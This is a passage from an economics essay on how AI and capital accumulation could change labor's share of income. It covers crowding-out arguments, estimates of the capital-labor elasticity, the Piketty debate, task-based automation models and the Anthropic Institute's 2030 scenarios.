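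Other economists point to market power. *Declining Labor and Capital Shares* (Barkai 2020) separates what firms must pay to use capital from the pure profit left after paying for all inputs. It estimates that the shares of income going to labor and capital both fell, and only the share going to pure profit rose. That is hard to reconcile with automation, which should raise spending on machines. However, the result depends on the return that investors are assumed to require, and assuming a higher return would count some of the profit as a cost of capital.

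*The Fall of the Labor Share and the Rise of Superstar Firms* (Autor, Dorn and colleagues, 2020) found that the labor share fell mainly because sales moved toward large firms with low labor shares, rather than because it fell inside the typical firm. Industries that became more concentrated also saw larger declines. These large firms may have won customers by being more productive, so concentration alone does not prove that they overcharge.

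Some evidence suggests that globalization contributed to the earlier decline in the labor share. Elsby and colleagues found that labor shares fell most in the American industries where exposure to imports grew most, and calculated that this could account for 3.3 of the 3.9 percentage points that the payroll share lost over 25 years. Employers had apparently moved the labor-intensive parts of production abroad. But import competition grew fastest in the 1990s and 2000s, so it is unlikely to explain the steep decline since the pandemic.

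The 2026 data do not show which cause dominates now. Across nonfarm business, labor cost per unit of output rose 1.8 percent over the year to the third quarter, so the labor share fell only if prices rose faster. For nonfinancial corporations, labor cost per unit fell 0.8 percent while profit per unit rose 18.7 percent. Either growing market power or a wave of automation whose savings firms have not yet had to pass on to customers would produce that pattern. AI is not necessarily responsible. *Workers’ share of America’s income is at a record low* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that Gregory Daco, chief economist at the consultancy EY-Parthenon, thinks the recent productivity gains predate AI.

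The effect of a falling labor share on wages depends on what causes the fall. Autor and Kausik argue that in a competitive economy, a fall caused by better technology can raise wages, because output grows by a larger percentage than the labor share shrinks. They estimate that a 1 percent fall in the American labor share raises wages by 2.4 percent. If market power causes the fall, they expect wages to drop, with no offsetting gain in output.

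Their distinction is sound, but the estimate depends on the unit used to measure capital. To a first approximation, their formula for the percentage change in the wage when the labor share λ rises by 1 percent is 1 − λ ln *k*, where *k* is capital per hour of work. Measured in dollars, American capital per hour is in the hundreds, which makes the result negative, so a lower labor share raises wages. Measured in thousands of dollars, *k* is below 1 and its logarithm is negative, which makes the result positive, so a lower labor share reduces wages. The unit matters because the formula holds measured productivity constant while the labor share changes, and what it means to hold productivity constant depends on the unit.

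### Krugman's crowding-out argument

In October 2026, the economist Paul Krugman proposed another way AI could lower the labor share, even if it replaces no one. *AI Versus Everything Else* (Krugman 2026) starts from an economy near full employment, where spending on data centers competes with other investment for the same savings. That competition raises interest rates, and builders of houses, offices and factories cut back. AI firms keep investing, partly because borrowing costs matter less for chips that will soon be obsolete than for buildings that last decades.

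Krugman's main evidence is that investment in information technology and software has risen as a percentage of GDP since the start of 2023, while all other investment has fallen. During the 1990s technology boom, other investment rose too because large inflows of foreign money helped pay for both, but Krugman sees no such inflow now.

In *Will AI Crowd Out Jobs?*, Krugman (2026) points out how few people data centers employ. A large one costs about $8.2 billion, according to a paper by Stijn Van Nieuwerburgh, and typically needs 50 to 150 workers once it is running. The average American worker uses about $700,000 of fixed assets, so the same money would support more than 10,000 jobs elsewhere. Van Nieuwerburgh expects the largest cloud companies to spend over $10 trillion on data centers through 2032. Krugman concludes that this capital will employ roughly ten million fewer people than it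 would have in other industries. He expects these people to find other work, but he also expects the weaker demand for labor to hold down wages. In *AI, Rising Inequality and Rising Oligarchy*, Krugman (2026) argues that the labor share will therefore fall even faster than it did before the boom.

Economists at Goldman Sachs had reached a very different view of the first step two months earlier. Axios' *Quantifying the AI boom crowding-out effect* (2026) reports that they put AI investment at about $600 billion for the year, or 2 percent of GDP. They agreed that data centers draw construction workers and equipment away from other projects, but estimated that AI borrowing had raised companies' borrowing costs by only 0.05 percentage points and cut other investment by perhaps $10 billion. Krugman, by contrast, regards the AI boom as the main cause of the rise in long-term interest rates. The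 fall in other investment does not show which view is right, because high rates would reduce it whatever their cause.

County data provide a partial test of Krugman's claim about jobs. *Data Centers and Local Economies in the Age of AI* (Alvarez, Argente and colleagues, 2026) finds lasting employment gains where data centers open, so counting only a center's own staff misses jobs around it. The finding cannot refute Krugman's claim, since the gains may have come at the expense of jobs elsewhere.

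The comparison with average capital per worker also overstates the loss, because total fixed assets include houses, which employ almost nobody once they are built. Krugman names housing as one of the main kinds of investment that AI displaces. If a data center replaces a housing development, the economy loses few permanent jobs.

Crowding out is too slow to explain the record low of 2026. About 160 million workers use $700,000 of capital each, or some $110 trillion in total. Even if every dollar of this year's AI investment displaced a dollar of other investment, the rest of the economy would have only about 0.5 percent less capital. With σ_KL at 0.5 and a labor share of 60 percent, that lowers the share by about a tenth of a point. Displacing the full $10 trillion would lower the labor share in the rest of the economy by about 2.3 points, so Krugman's mechanism could matter by the early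 2030s if crowding out is as complete as he believes. If σ_KL were above 1, the labor share there would rise instead, although the growth of an AI sector with hardly any workers would still pull down the national average.

### What a forecaster can infer from the record

A forecaster who assumed in late 1960, when labor's share of business output peaked, that the share would stay constant would have overstated it by less than 4 percent in early 2000. The same assumption made in early 2000 would have overstated the share by 21 percent in the third quarter of 2026. Extending the earlier decline of about 0.06 percentage points a year would have put the share at 62 percent in 2026, still 18 percent above the actual figure.

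The Kaldor facts support a fixed labor share over a few years but give little support for one under transformative AI, because each explanation for the stability relies on a condition that AI could remove. One requires inventors to keep making scarce workers more effective, and another requires improvements in existing machines to keep pace with the automation of new tasks. Mookherjee and Ray's *Growth, Automation, and the Long Run Share of Labor* describes an economy in which capital accumulation alone takes the labor share to zero, so gradually that real wages could rise indefinitely. An observer with a few decades of data could easily mistake the early part of that decline for a mild downward drift.

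Projecting the recent fall forward in a straight line is equally unreliable. If the labor share kept falling at its average pace since 2000, it would be about 43 percent in 2050, lower than the median economist in Karger and colleagues' survey expects even under rapid AI progress. At the average pace since 1960, it would be about 48 percent. A forecaster who prefers one starting date to the other needs a reason to think that the causes of the decline since then will continue. If imports caused much of the decline in the 2000s, for instance, the steeper projection extends a loss that we have no particular reason to expect AI to repeat.

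## How capital accumulation changes the labor share

When firms install more machines, labor's share of income can fall toward zero, as in Mookherjee and Ray's model, or owners can build so many machines that they earn less in total than before. The outcome depends on the capital-labor elasticity, σ_KL, which economists have been trying to measure since the 1960s.

### The formula for income shares

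The derivation starts from the CES function introduced earlier:

Y = [a(AK)^ρ + (1 − a)(BL)^ρ]^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ_KL − 1)/σ_KL

Under competition, a unit of capital earns ∂Y/∂K and a worker earns ∂Y/∂L. Multiplying by the quantities gives total incomes:

capital income = a(AK)^ρ Y^(1−ρ)

labor income = (1 − a)(BL)^ρ Y^(1−ρ)

Dividing the first line by the second cancels output:

capital income / labor income = [a/(1 − a)] × (AK/BL)^((σ_KL − 1)/σ_KL)

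AK/BL is the effective capital-labor ratio, which is the ratio of machines to workers with each weighted by its productivity. More capital raises the labor share if σ_KL is below 1, which makes the exponent negative, and lowers it if σ_KL is above 1, which makes the exponent positive.

In the table, the labor share starts at 60 percent and effective capital per worker rises tenfold. The last three columns are multiples of the starting level.

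| σ_KL | Labor share | Output | Wage | Total capital income |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 94% | 1.6 | 2.4 | 0.2 |
| 0.9 | 66% | 2.3 | 2.6 | 2.0 |
| 1 | 60% | 2.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| 1.25 | 49% | 2.9 | 2.3 | 3.7 |
| 2 | 32% | 3.5 | 1.9 | 5.9 |

A forecaster who predicted output correctly but held the labor share at 60 percent would overstate labor income by 86 percent at an elasticity of 2 and understate it by 36 percent at 0.5. The wage varies much less than the share because workers get a smaller fraction of a larger output at a high elasticity. In every row, the wage roughly doubles or more.

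In the first row, owners have ten times as much capital and about a quarter of their old income. *Capital in the 22nd Century*, an essay by Trammell and Dwarkesh Patel, compares this to a desert where a few people own all the oases. Any one of them gains by digging another well, but if they all dig until the desert is a swamp, the price of water falls by more than the quantity rises. Real savers would probably stop long before that point, so the first row shows how strong the effect is and is not a forecast.

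Better technology also changes the labor share through the effective capital-labor ratio. Suppose σ_KL is 0.5 and an AI assistant makes every worker twice as effective. The ratio halves, and the labor share falls from 60 to 43 percent. Output rises by 43 percent, but the wage initially rises by only 2 percent. The labor share recovers and the wage rises further as firms install enough capital to match the more effective workforce, which can take years.

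The table also assumes that the elasticity stays the same through a tenfold change, which would take 78 years at 3 percent a year. *Comment on Barnett (2025)*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, gives a reason to doubt this. If an economy has many stages of production, some harder to automate than others, the hard stages matter more as everything else becomes abundant, and the economy behaves as though its elasticity has fallen. A high elasticity measured today may therefore not last through a very large change. New technology could also raise an elasticity that is low today.

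### Why shares and wages have different thresholds

With only two factors and constant returns to scale, more capital cannot lower the wage. Trammell and Korinek derive this from the fact that the two factors' incomes add up to output:

K × ∂Y/∂K + L × ∂Y/∂L = Y

Differentiating both sides with respect to K and rearranging gives

∂²Y/∂L∂K = −(K/L) × ∂²Y/∂K²

The left side is the effect of more capital on the wage. The right side is zero or positive as long as each additional unit of capital is worth no more than the one before it. So accumulation lowers the labor share if the elasticity is above 1, but it does not lower the wage, however high the elasticity is.

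For more capital to reduce wages, the model needs a third factor. Yango (2026), in *Automation and Aging in General Equilibrium*, separates AI capital, written M here, from physical capital K:

Y = K^α [L^ρ + (φM)^ρ]^((1−α)/ρ)

Here φ is the productivity of AI, and ρ comes from the elasticity of substitution between labor and AI. If *m* is AI's part of the combined income of labor and AI, a 1 percent increase in AI capital changes

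- output by (1 − α)*m* percent
- the labor share by −ρ*m* percent
- the wage by (1 − α − ρ)*m* percent

The wage equals the labor share times output per worker, so its percentage change is roughly the sum of theirs. The labor share falls when ρ is above zero (a labor-AI elasticity above 1). The wage falls only when ρ exceeds 1 − α (an elasticity above 1/α, or about 3 with Yango's α of 0.33). Between 1 and 3, more AI raises pay but lowers labor's share. At Yango's elasticity of 2, a 10 percent increase in AI capital raises output by 1.38 percent and the wage by 0.35 percent, and lowers the labor share by 1.03 percent, or about half a percentage point.

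Wages can fall in this model because AI and people use the same offices, vehicles and equipment, and the calculation holds physical capital and working hours fixed. If investors added physical capital in proportion to the combined supply of labor and AI, the wage threshold would disappear. The threshold therefore describes a transition in which AI spreads faster than firms can add physical capital.

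Yango regards a fall in wages as empirically implausible, since published estimates of capital-labor substitution lie well below 3. But the threshold also depends on how easily physical capital substitutes for the combination of labor and AI. Yango's main model fixes that second elasticity at 1, and a robustness check gives the general rule:

wage threshold = second elasticity / physical capital's share of income

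With the share at a third, a second elasticity of 0.8 lowers the threshold to 2.4. A second elasticity of 0.5 lowers it to 1.5, which is below Yango's own labor-AI elasticity of 2, so more AI would reduce wages. Past estimates mostly measure how buildings and machinery combine with human work, so they are arguably a better guide to the second elasticity than to the labor-AI elasticity. Many of them are close to 0.5, which makes a temporary fall in wages more plausible than Yango suggests.

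### How economists estimate the elasticity

Most methods rely on the condition that firms choose the cheapest mix of inputs. For a CES function, it implies

log(K/L) = constant + σ_KL × log(w/r) + (σ_KL − 1) × log(A/B)

where w is the wage and r the rental price of capital.

Economists cannot observe A and B directly. On Uzawa's balanced growth path, wages and capital per worker grow at the same rate while the rental price stays constant, whatever the true value of σ_KL. An economist who ignored technology would always conclude that σ_KL is exactly 1, so long-run national trends can appear to support Cobb-Douglas even if it is wrong.

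*The Elasticity of Substitution Between Capital and Labour in the US Economy* (Knoblach, Roessler and Zwerschke, 2020) combines 2,419 US estimates from 77 studies published between 1961 and 2017. It finds that the estimates differ mainly because the studies treat technology differently. It puts the long-run elasticity for the whole economy between 0.45 and 0.87, and rejects Cobb-Douglas throughout.

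*Measuring Capital-Labor Substitution* (Gechert, Havranek and colleagues, 2021), a larger review, collected 3,186 estimates of the elasticity from 121 studies. With each study weighted equally, the average was 0.9, close to 1. Gechert and colleagues then tested for publication bias. A researcher with noisy data can reach statistical significance only with a large estimate, so if significant results are more likely to be published, the least precise studies will report the highest elasticities. They found that pattern, and correcting for it reduced the average to 0.5.

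Gechert and colleagues reached their preferred figure of 0.3, with an upper bound of 0.6, by correcting for selective reporting and giving more weight to better methods. The two choices that mattered most were comparing industries instead of countries and using information about capital's rental price as well as the wage. They acknowledge that best practice is subjective, so the figure of 0.5, which corrects for selective reporting without ranking the methods, seems safer to use. The two reviews also disagree about why estimates vary, since Gechert and colleagues found that assumptions about technology made little systematic difference. Both reviews agree that the elasticity is below 1.

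*Micro Data and Macro Technology* (Oberfield and Raval, 2014) builds up the aggregate elasticity from individual plants instead of national trends. When wages rise, each plant uses somewhat more machinery, and customers switch toward plants that already relied less on labor, because their prices rise less. If, hypothetically, the first response had an elasticity of 0.4 and a weight of 90 percent, and the second an elasticity of 3 and a weight of 10 percent, the aggregate elasticity would be 0.66, well above the 0.4 for a single plant. Yango puts Oberfield and Raval's later estimates at 0.5 to 0.7.

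Young (2013) used data on 35 American industries from 1960 to 2005 and concluded that the aggregate elasticity is probably below 0.62. The elasticity also appeared to be below 1 in a large majority of the industries.

Karabarbounis and Neiman (2014) produced the best-known estimate above 1 for the elasticity of substitution between capital and labor, about 1.3. They compared trends across countries and found that labor shares had fallen further where the price of investment goods had fallen faster, as expected if firms readily replace workers with cheaper machines. Their estimate made the falling price of equipment, especially computers, a leading explanation for the worldwide decline in the labor share.

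Glover and Short (2019) revisited the question with the same data on labor shares and investment prices. The cost of using a machine depends on the return that savers require as well as on the machine's price, so they derived a fuller measure of the rental price from growth theory. Its trend was only weakly related to the labor share across countries, and in most samples the relation ran in the opposite direction. They estimate an elasticity near or below 1, which considerably weakens the case for the earlier estimate of 1.3, because that estimate depended on using investment prices alone.

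The next table applies each estimate to the share formula. It starts from a 60 percent labor share and doubles the effective capital-labor ratio.

| Source | Evidence | σ_KL | Resulting labor share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gechert and colleagues, preferred methods | 121 studies | 0.3 | 88% |
| Gechert and colleagues, corrected for publication bias only | 121 studies | 0.5 | 75% |
| Knoblach and colleagues | 77 American studies | 0.45–0.87 | 78–62% |
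| Oberfield and Raval | American manufacturing plants | 0.5–0.7 | 75–67% |
| Young | 35 American industries | below 0.62 | about 70% or more |
| Glover and Short | Trends across countries | near or below 1 | about 60% or more |
| Karabarbounis and Neiman | Trends across countries | about 1.3 | 56% |

On most of this evidence, a forecaster who holds the labor share fixed while capital outgrows effective labor will understate workers' income, although with AI people usually worry about overstating it.

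### The dispute over Piketty's assumption

The elasticity became the subject of a public argument after the French economist Thomas Piketty published *Capital in the Twenty-First Century* in 2013. Piketty argued that wealthy families save more and earn higher returns than others, so their fortunes grow faster than the economy unless wars, taxes or reckless heirs intervene. The book also predicted that, as capital grew relative to income, its owners would receive a growing share of income. That second step requires an elasticity above 1, because in a CES economy

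capital share = a(AK/Y)^ρ

If the capital stock grows from four years of output to six, a capital share of 40 percent rises to 46 percent when the elasticity of substitution between capital and labor is 1.5, and falls to 27 percent when it is 0.5.

Piketty's evidence came from Britain and France, which had less capital relative to output in the middle of the twentieth century than they had before or have now. With an elasticity below 1, that scarcity should have raised capital's share of income, but the share dipped. Trammell and Patel suggest several other explanations for the dip. Governments regulated capital unusually heavily in those decades. Consumers may have shifted toward goods that need less capital. And after wartime destruction, there may have been so much useful equipment to replace that returns barely fell as the capital stock recovered.

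The economist Matthew Rognlie raised three more technical objections in 2014. As Trammell and Patel summarize them, the capital stock and the capital share moved in opposite directions in both countries once one corrects for depreciation and the relative price of capital goods and excludes housing.

Prices matter because Piketty measured capital at its market value. If houses double in price and rents double with them, capital and capital income both rise relative to the rest of the economy, even if no one builds more houses. A researcher who treats the higher value as accumulation will find an elasticity above 1.

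Housing's share of income is a poor test of whether machines can replace workers, because it depends mainly on how much people will pay for space and location. Rognlie's later finding about housing and the American capital share is a problem for Piketty's account for the same reason.

Depreciation matters because any fall in the return on capital is proportionally larger after subtracting it. Suppose capital earns 10 percent a year before depreciation and loses 5 percent of its value. If accumulation lowers the gross return by a fifth, from 10 to 8 percent, the net return falls by two fifths, from 5 to 3 percent. In general,

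net elasticity = gross elasticity × (net capital share / gross capital share)

In the US national accounts for early 2026, excluding taxes on production, capital's share is 45 percent before depreciation and 33 percent after. With these shares, a gross elasticity of 1.25 corresponds to a net elasticity of 0.92. Capital accumulation would raise the net capital share only if the gross elasticity exceeded about 1.37, which is higher than even Karabarbounis and Neiman's estimate. At any gross elasticity between 1 and 1.37, more capital lowers labor's share of gross output but raises its share of net income, so forecasters using different measures could reach opposite conclusions about the same economy.

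Trammell and Patel give four further reasons for thinking that Piketty was wrong about the past.

1. The capital share stayed between 20 and 40 percent for centuries, which would be a coincidence if capital could readily replace labor.
2. Direct estimates contradict an elasticity above 1, and among technologically advanced countries, those with more capital per worker tend to have lower capital shares.
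3. Inventors have mostly tried to save labor. If an economy had a hundred workers and a thousand robots that could do the same work, a 1 percent improvement in the robots would be worth ten times as much as one in the workers.
4. If capital could drive growth without labor, each advance in technology could raise the growth rate permanently, but growth in leading economies has been roughly steady.

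The second reason is the most convincing. The first is incomplete without the third, because an elasticity below 1 does not by itself keep the share stable. In the tenfold table, labor's share rises to 94 percent. The fourth is weak evidence against an elasticity only slightly above 1, because at 1.25 growth would still depend on new technology, much as it does now. Accumulating capital endlessly without better machines would reduce output per unit of capital to about 1 percent of its present level, far too little to cover depreciation.

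Piketty (2025), in *Capital in the 21st Century, Ten Years Later*, does not defend the elasticity and attributes inequality mostly to politics and institutions. That view is consistent with an elasticity below 1 and with the suggestion that regulation held down capital's share in mid-century Britain and France, but it gives forecasters no reason to expect accumulation alone to lower the labor share.

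Trammell and Patel think Piketty will probably be right about the future. In the past, they argue, accumulation corrected itself because tools lost value when there were too few workers to use them. Sufficiently advanced AI and robotics would do the work instead, so returns would hold up as capital multiplied, and the capital share would rise toward 100 percent. They expect this only if machines remove labor as a bottleneck. If some important goods and services still require people, Trammell and Patel think the labor share could rise instead.

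In *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, Albrecht (2026) accepts that AI could make substitution easy enough for the capital share to rise, but argues that it need not reach 100 percent. An elasticity of substitution above 1 means that capital's share rises as capital accumulates, but doesn't determine how far. The share might go from 30 to 70 percent and stop there, because accumulation ends once the return on capital no longer covers depreciation and what savers require. Albrecht adds that rapid progress in AI makes last year's equipment obsolete, which raises the return that owners need. This is a good reason to treat a fall in labor's share and its disappearance as separate forecasts.

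### Whether past estimates apply to AI

Every estimate in the table comes from an economy in which machines needed people to build, operate and repair them. Applying the estimates to AI assumes that machines will still need people for this work, which is the point in dispute.

A model in Trammell and Korinek's survey shows how badly the inference could fail. Firms combine equipment and work in a Cobb-Douglas function, but they can also turn capital into robots that do the same work as people:

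Y = A(zK)^α (L + θ(1 − z)K)^(1−α)

Here *z* is the part of capital used as equipment, and one unit of capital makes θ robots' worth of labor. Firms build no robots while wages are low. They begin when a robot that replaces one worker costs less than

(K/L) × (1 − α)/α

If α is 0.4 and each American worker has about $700,000 of fixed assets, the figure from Krugman's argument, then the break-even price is $1.05 million for a robot that lasts as long as other capital and can do everything the worker does. While robots cost more than that, an economist would measure an elasticity of substitution between capital and labor of exactly 1. Once robots cost less, capital and labor become perfect substitutes at the margin. The economist could not work out the new elasticity from data collected before the change, however extensive.

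Some evidence suggests that newer kinds of capital already substitute for labor more easily than traditional capital does. Aum and Shin's *Is Software Eating the World?* uses data on Korean firms and establishments to estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.6 between equipment and labor and 1.6 between software and labor. Jerbashian's *On the elasticity of substitution between labor and ICT and IP capital* finds a similar division in European countries, where computing equipment, communications technology and intellectual property were together gross substitutes for labor, while traditional capital was a gross complement. The implied elasticity for all capital was below 1 but rose over time.

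The overall elasticity of substitution between capital and labor, σ_KL, could change even if the separate elasticities for software and other capital stay the same. As a rough estimate, averaging Aum and Shin's figures, weighted by capital income, gives a σ_KL of 0.7 if software earns 10% of that income and above 1 if it earns more than 40%. An elasticity that fits the past several decades could therefore be too low for an economy that invests mostly in software and AI.

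The way national accounts treat intellectual property makes this evidence harder to interpret. A World Economic Forum article (2016) describes research in which intellectual property grew from 8 percent of American investment in 1947 to 26 percent in 2013. In that research, counting it as capital produces an elasticity of substitution above 1 and accounts for the entire decline in the labor share. Part of that result comes from the accounting. Suppose a firm has value added of 100 and pays wages of 60, including 10 to its researchers. If statisticians reclassify the research as investment, value added rises to 110 and the labor share falls from 60 to 55 percent, although nobody's pay has changed. Some of the apparent substitution between intellectual property and labor may also come from this reclassification.

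A low measured elasticity of substitution between capital and labor is still the best available guide for the next few years. Yango notes that direct estimates of how AI substitutes for labor are scarce, and Albrecht that present estimates are far from what the more extreme scenarios require. The capital stock also changes slowly, since this year's AI investment equals only about 0.5 percent of existing American capital. Even if AI came to earn a tenth of all capital income and had an elasticity of 3 with labor, while all other capital had an elasticity of 0.5, the average would be only 0.75. A forecaster looking five years ahead would need unusual evidence to choose a value above 1, but one looking to 2050 should try values both above and below 1.

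The labor share can still fall when the elasticity is low, however. The formula shows the effect of a change in the effective capital-labor ratio when the weight *a* stays the same, but automation can change *a* by letting capital take over work that only people could do before. According to the later version of *Micro Data and Macro Technology*, labor's share of income in American manufacturing fell by more than 15 percentage points over several decades. With an elasticity below 1, faster accumulation of capital should have raised that share, so something else must have reduced the demand for labor, such as automation or offshoring. A forecaster who puts an elasticity of 0.5 into a CES function and treats AI as more of the same capital would predict a rising labor share even if AI were taking over one task after another.

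## How automating tasks changes the labor share

Economists use a task model to work out how automation changes the weights on capital and labor. In this model, production consists of separate tasks, and firms choose between people and machines for each one.

### The task model

Zeira (1998), in *Workers, Machines, and Economic Growth*, studied inventions that reduce the labor a firm needs but raise the capital it needs. In the simplest version of the model, as Aghion, Jones and Jones explain in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, output is a Cobb-Douglas combination of many tasks. A person can do any of them, and a machine can do a task once someone has invented a way to automate it. If firms assign the work efficiently, total output is

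Y = Z K^α L^(1−α)

where α is the combined weight of the automated tasks. If AI takes over tasks with a tenth of the total weight, α rises by 0.1 and the labor share falls by 10 points.

Firms adopt a machine only if it costs less than the workers it replaces. Zeira found that labor-saving inventions spread only in highly productive countries, where wages are high enough to justify the expense.

Taken literally, this model implies that automation should have raised both the growth rate and the capital share ever since the Industrial Revolution. Aghion and colleagues point out that this contradicts the Kaldor facts. Later economists kept Zeira's treatment of automation but replaced the Cobb-Douglas combination with a CES one. Their version follows three rules.

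1. Within a task, people and machines are perfect substitutes. Restrepo (2023), in *Automation*, a review of this research, gives the example of a robot that welds car parts as well as a human welder does.
2. Each task goes to the cheaper factor. If a lawyer costs $100 an hour and reviews two contracts in that time, each review costs $50. A firm will switch to software that does the same job for $30, but not to software that needs $60 of computing.
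3. Across production, tasks are gross complements, so σ_T is below 1. With σ_T at 0.5, a task whose cost falls by half takes up about 29 percent less of total spending.

### Displacement and the productivity effect

When a machine takes over a task, the owners of capital receive everything that firms spend on that task, even if the machine is only slightly cheaper than the workers. *Automation and New Tasks* (Acemoglu and Restrepo, 2019) calls this the displacement effect. The cost saving also makes the economy more productive, which raises demand for the work people still do. The paper calls this the productivity effect.

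A small example shows how the two effects combine. Labor receives 60 percent of income, and machines take over a tenth of the work that people do, or 6 percent of all spending. The task elasticity is 0.5, and investors supply as much capital as firms want at an unchanged rental price. The capital share then becomes

40 + 6 × (1 − cost saving)^0.5 percent

where the cost saving compares the machine with the wage before automation.

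| Cost saving on the automated tasks | Labor share | Wage | Output per worker |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 54.0% | unchanged | +11% |
| 20% | 54.6% | +2% | +12% |
| 50% | 55.8% | +7% | +15% |
| 90% | 58.1% | +16% | +20% |
| 99% | 59.4% | +21% | +22% |

Output rises even in the first row, because the displaced workers move to other tasks and firms rent more capital to do the old ones. All of the extra output pays for that capital. A forecaster who assumed fixed shares would expect wages to rise by 11 percent, but they don't rise.

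The labor share falls in every row, with the largest drop where automation reduces costs least. Acemoglu and Restrepo use the term "so-so technologies" for automation that displaces workers without making production much cheaper. Their examples include automated customer service and possibly some uses of AI on tasks that are still difficult for machines. If capital is scarce, such a technology can reduce wages as well as the labor share.

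As in Jones and Liu's formula, the labor share rises when machines get cheaper and falls when more tasks are automated. The most capable machines therefore do not necessarily reduce it the most, and a forecaster needs separate estimates of how many tasks AI will take over and how much it will save on each.

### Why low elasticities do not protect the labor share

If σ_T equals 1 in the example, the labor share is 54 percent in every row. With σ_T above 1, the share falls further as the machine gets cheaper. Complementarity between tasks therefore reduces labor's loss but cannot turn it into a gain, since even a free machine would only return the labor share to its original 60 percent. Restrepo derives a similar result, in which the labor shares of firms and industries that automate fall relative to others' at any task elasticity.

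A low capital-labor elasticity doesn't prevent the fall either. In the task model, firms respond to a higher wage in two ways. They spend differently across tasks, which σ_T measures, and they hand over the tasks for which a machine was already almost as cheap. Restrepo shows that σ_KL is the sum of the two responses:

σ_KL = σ_T + substitution in marginal tasks

The second response is zero or positive, so σ_KL is at least σ_T. If the true σ_KL is 0.5, as one of the corrected averages in the literature suggests, σ_T is at most 0.5.

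Both elasticities describe how firms react to prices when the available technology is given. Neither describes what happens when someone invents a machine for a task that no machine could do before. Acemoglu and Restrepo separate the two kinds of change in a formula for the labor share:

labor share = Γ / [Γ + (1 − Γ) × c^(1−σ)]

Γ is labor's weight in production, which depends on which tasks people do. The other term, c, is the cost of capital relative to labor, with both adjusted for productivity. If the assignment of tasks doesn't change, σ is both the task elasticity and the capital-labor elasticity.

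Suppose that c starts at 1 and automation reduces Γ from 0.6 to 0.5. The labor share falls from 60 to 50 percent, whatever the elasticity. To bring it back to 60 percent, capital would have to become 56 percent cheaper relative to labor if σ is 0.5, and 87 percent cheaper if σ is 0.8, the value that Acemoglu and Restrepo use for American industries. The closer σ is to 1, the less a given fall in the relative price of capital raises the labor share.

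Automation can therefore lower the labor share even where the elasticity is below 1, as in American manufacturing. *Tasks At Work* (2025), a more recent survey of the model, distinguishes four kinds of technological change: making workers better at the tasks they already do, making capital better at the tasks it already does, automating tasks, and creating new ones. A production function with fixed weights can represent only the first two.

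Studies of particular machines support the prediction that automation lowers the labor share. According to Restrepo, research on American industries found that going from no industrial robots to 10 per thousand workers lowered an industry's labor share by 5 percentage points. The same increase raised value added by 12.5 percent and reduced employment by 6.25 percent. Another study attributes half of the decline in labor shares across 49 American industries from 1987 to 2016 to robots, specialized software and dedicated machinery such as self-checkouts.

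These comparisons between industries are good evidence for displacement where firms automate, but they can't measure the effect on the whole economy, because automation also changes wages elsewhere and moves production between industries. When American farmers adopted horse-drawn reapers and harvesters, labor's share of agricultural income fell from 33 percent in 1850 to 17 percent in 1870. Acemoglu and Restrepo argue that total demand for labor still rose, because activity moved to manufacturing, which used more labor. The labor share in industry rose from 47 to 55 percent between 1850 and 1890.

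Complementary tasks can also keep the labor share high when automation is almost complete. Aghion and colleagues simulate an economy in which firms automate a constant fraction of the remaining human tasks every year. People end up doing a vanishing fraction of the tasks, yet they still earn about two thirds of income, because the tasks they keep limit total output and become expensive as everything else gets cheaper. The result depends on the pace of automation, and the economists say that too little is known to predict whether automation will lower the labor share more than the falling prices of automated goods raise it. The result also requires that some tasks always remain for people, so it would not hold under full automation.

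### How far new tasks offset automation

New technology also creates work. Mechanized factories needed machinists, engineers and managers, and computers needed programmers and database designers. Acemoglu and Restrepo call the gain to labor from new tasks the reinstatement effect, and in their model it always raises the labor share. They report that about half of American employment growth between 1980 and 2015 was in occupations whose job titles or tasks changed.

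Their estimates of displacement and new-task creation in American industries take three steps.

1. They calculate how much the share should have changed because of wages and the cost of capital, using an elasticity of 0.8.
2. They subtract this from the actual change. The remainder is their estimate of the change in the work that people do.
3. They average the remainder over five years. If it is negative, they count it as automation, and if it is positive, as new tasks.

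Adding up the industries gives these contributions to the growth of total pay per person:

| Percent a year | 1947–1987 | 1987–2017 |
|---|---|---|
| Growth of total pay per person | 2.5 | 1.33 |
| Productivity effect | +2.4 | +1.54 |
| Displacement | −0.48 | −0.70 |
| New tasks | +0.47 | +0.35 |

Ordinary substitution and shifts between industries account for the small remaining differences. New tasks at first offset almost all of the displacement, but later offset half of it. Displacement was largest in manufacturing, at about 1.1 percent a year, or roughly 30 percent over the three decades.

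The third step assumes that an industry doesn't both automate tasks and create new ones in the same five years. If a bank replaces clerks with software while hiring security analysts, the two changes partly cancel out in the measurements. The estimates of automation and new tasks are therefore both probably too low, but the estimate of their net effect is more reliable.

A later paper by the same economists gives similar results. Robohub's *Study finds stronger links between automation and inequality* reports that, in industries adopting automation, displacement came to 17 percent of jobs from 1947 to 1987 and new tasks to 19 percent. From 1987 to 2016, the figures were 16 and 10 percent. Because the second period is eleven years shorter, average displacement rose from about 0.43 to 0.55 percent of jobs a year, even though the total fell slightly. New tasks fell from about 0.48 to 0.34 percent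 a year.

The historical record gives forecasters a plausible range for how quickly new tasks will appear as AI automates existing ones. If one new task appears for every task automated, the work available to people stays about the same, and if one appears for every two, people lose half as much work as the automation figures alone suggest. The task model doesn't require new tasks to appear at either rate. They may also appear too late to affect a short forecast, or AI may be able to do them from the start.

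### The Anthropic Institute's scenarios

The most detailed recent application of the task model to AI is *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026), published by the Anthropic Institute, which is part of the AI developer Anthropic. The paper models the American economy up to the start of 2030. It divides workers into cognitive occupations, such as management, sales and office work, and all others, such as construction and transport. In the model, AI directly affects only the tasks of cognitive occupations, which employ 62 percent of workers.

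The three scenarios differ mainly in five inputs.

| Input for 2030 | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks that AI can affect, as part of all paid work | 20% | 30% | 50% |
| How often people use AI for those tasks | 20% | 40% | 60% |
| Productivity gain where they use it | 35% | 57% | 123% |
| Part of AI use that automates rather than augments | 50% | 75% | 90% |
| New human tasks per automated task | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 |

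Multiplying the first two rows gives the part of all paid work that AI does or helps with: 4, 12 and 30 percent. Korinek and colleagues put it at 1.4 percent for mid-2026, based on a Census Bureau survey of firms and records of how people use Anthropic's AI model, Claude. AI's part of the work would therefore have to grow more than eightfold in three and a half years to reach the substantial scenario, and more than twentyfold to reach the extreme one.

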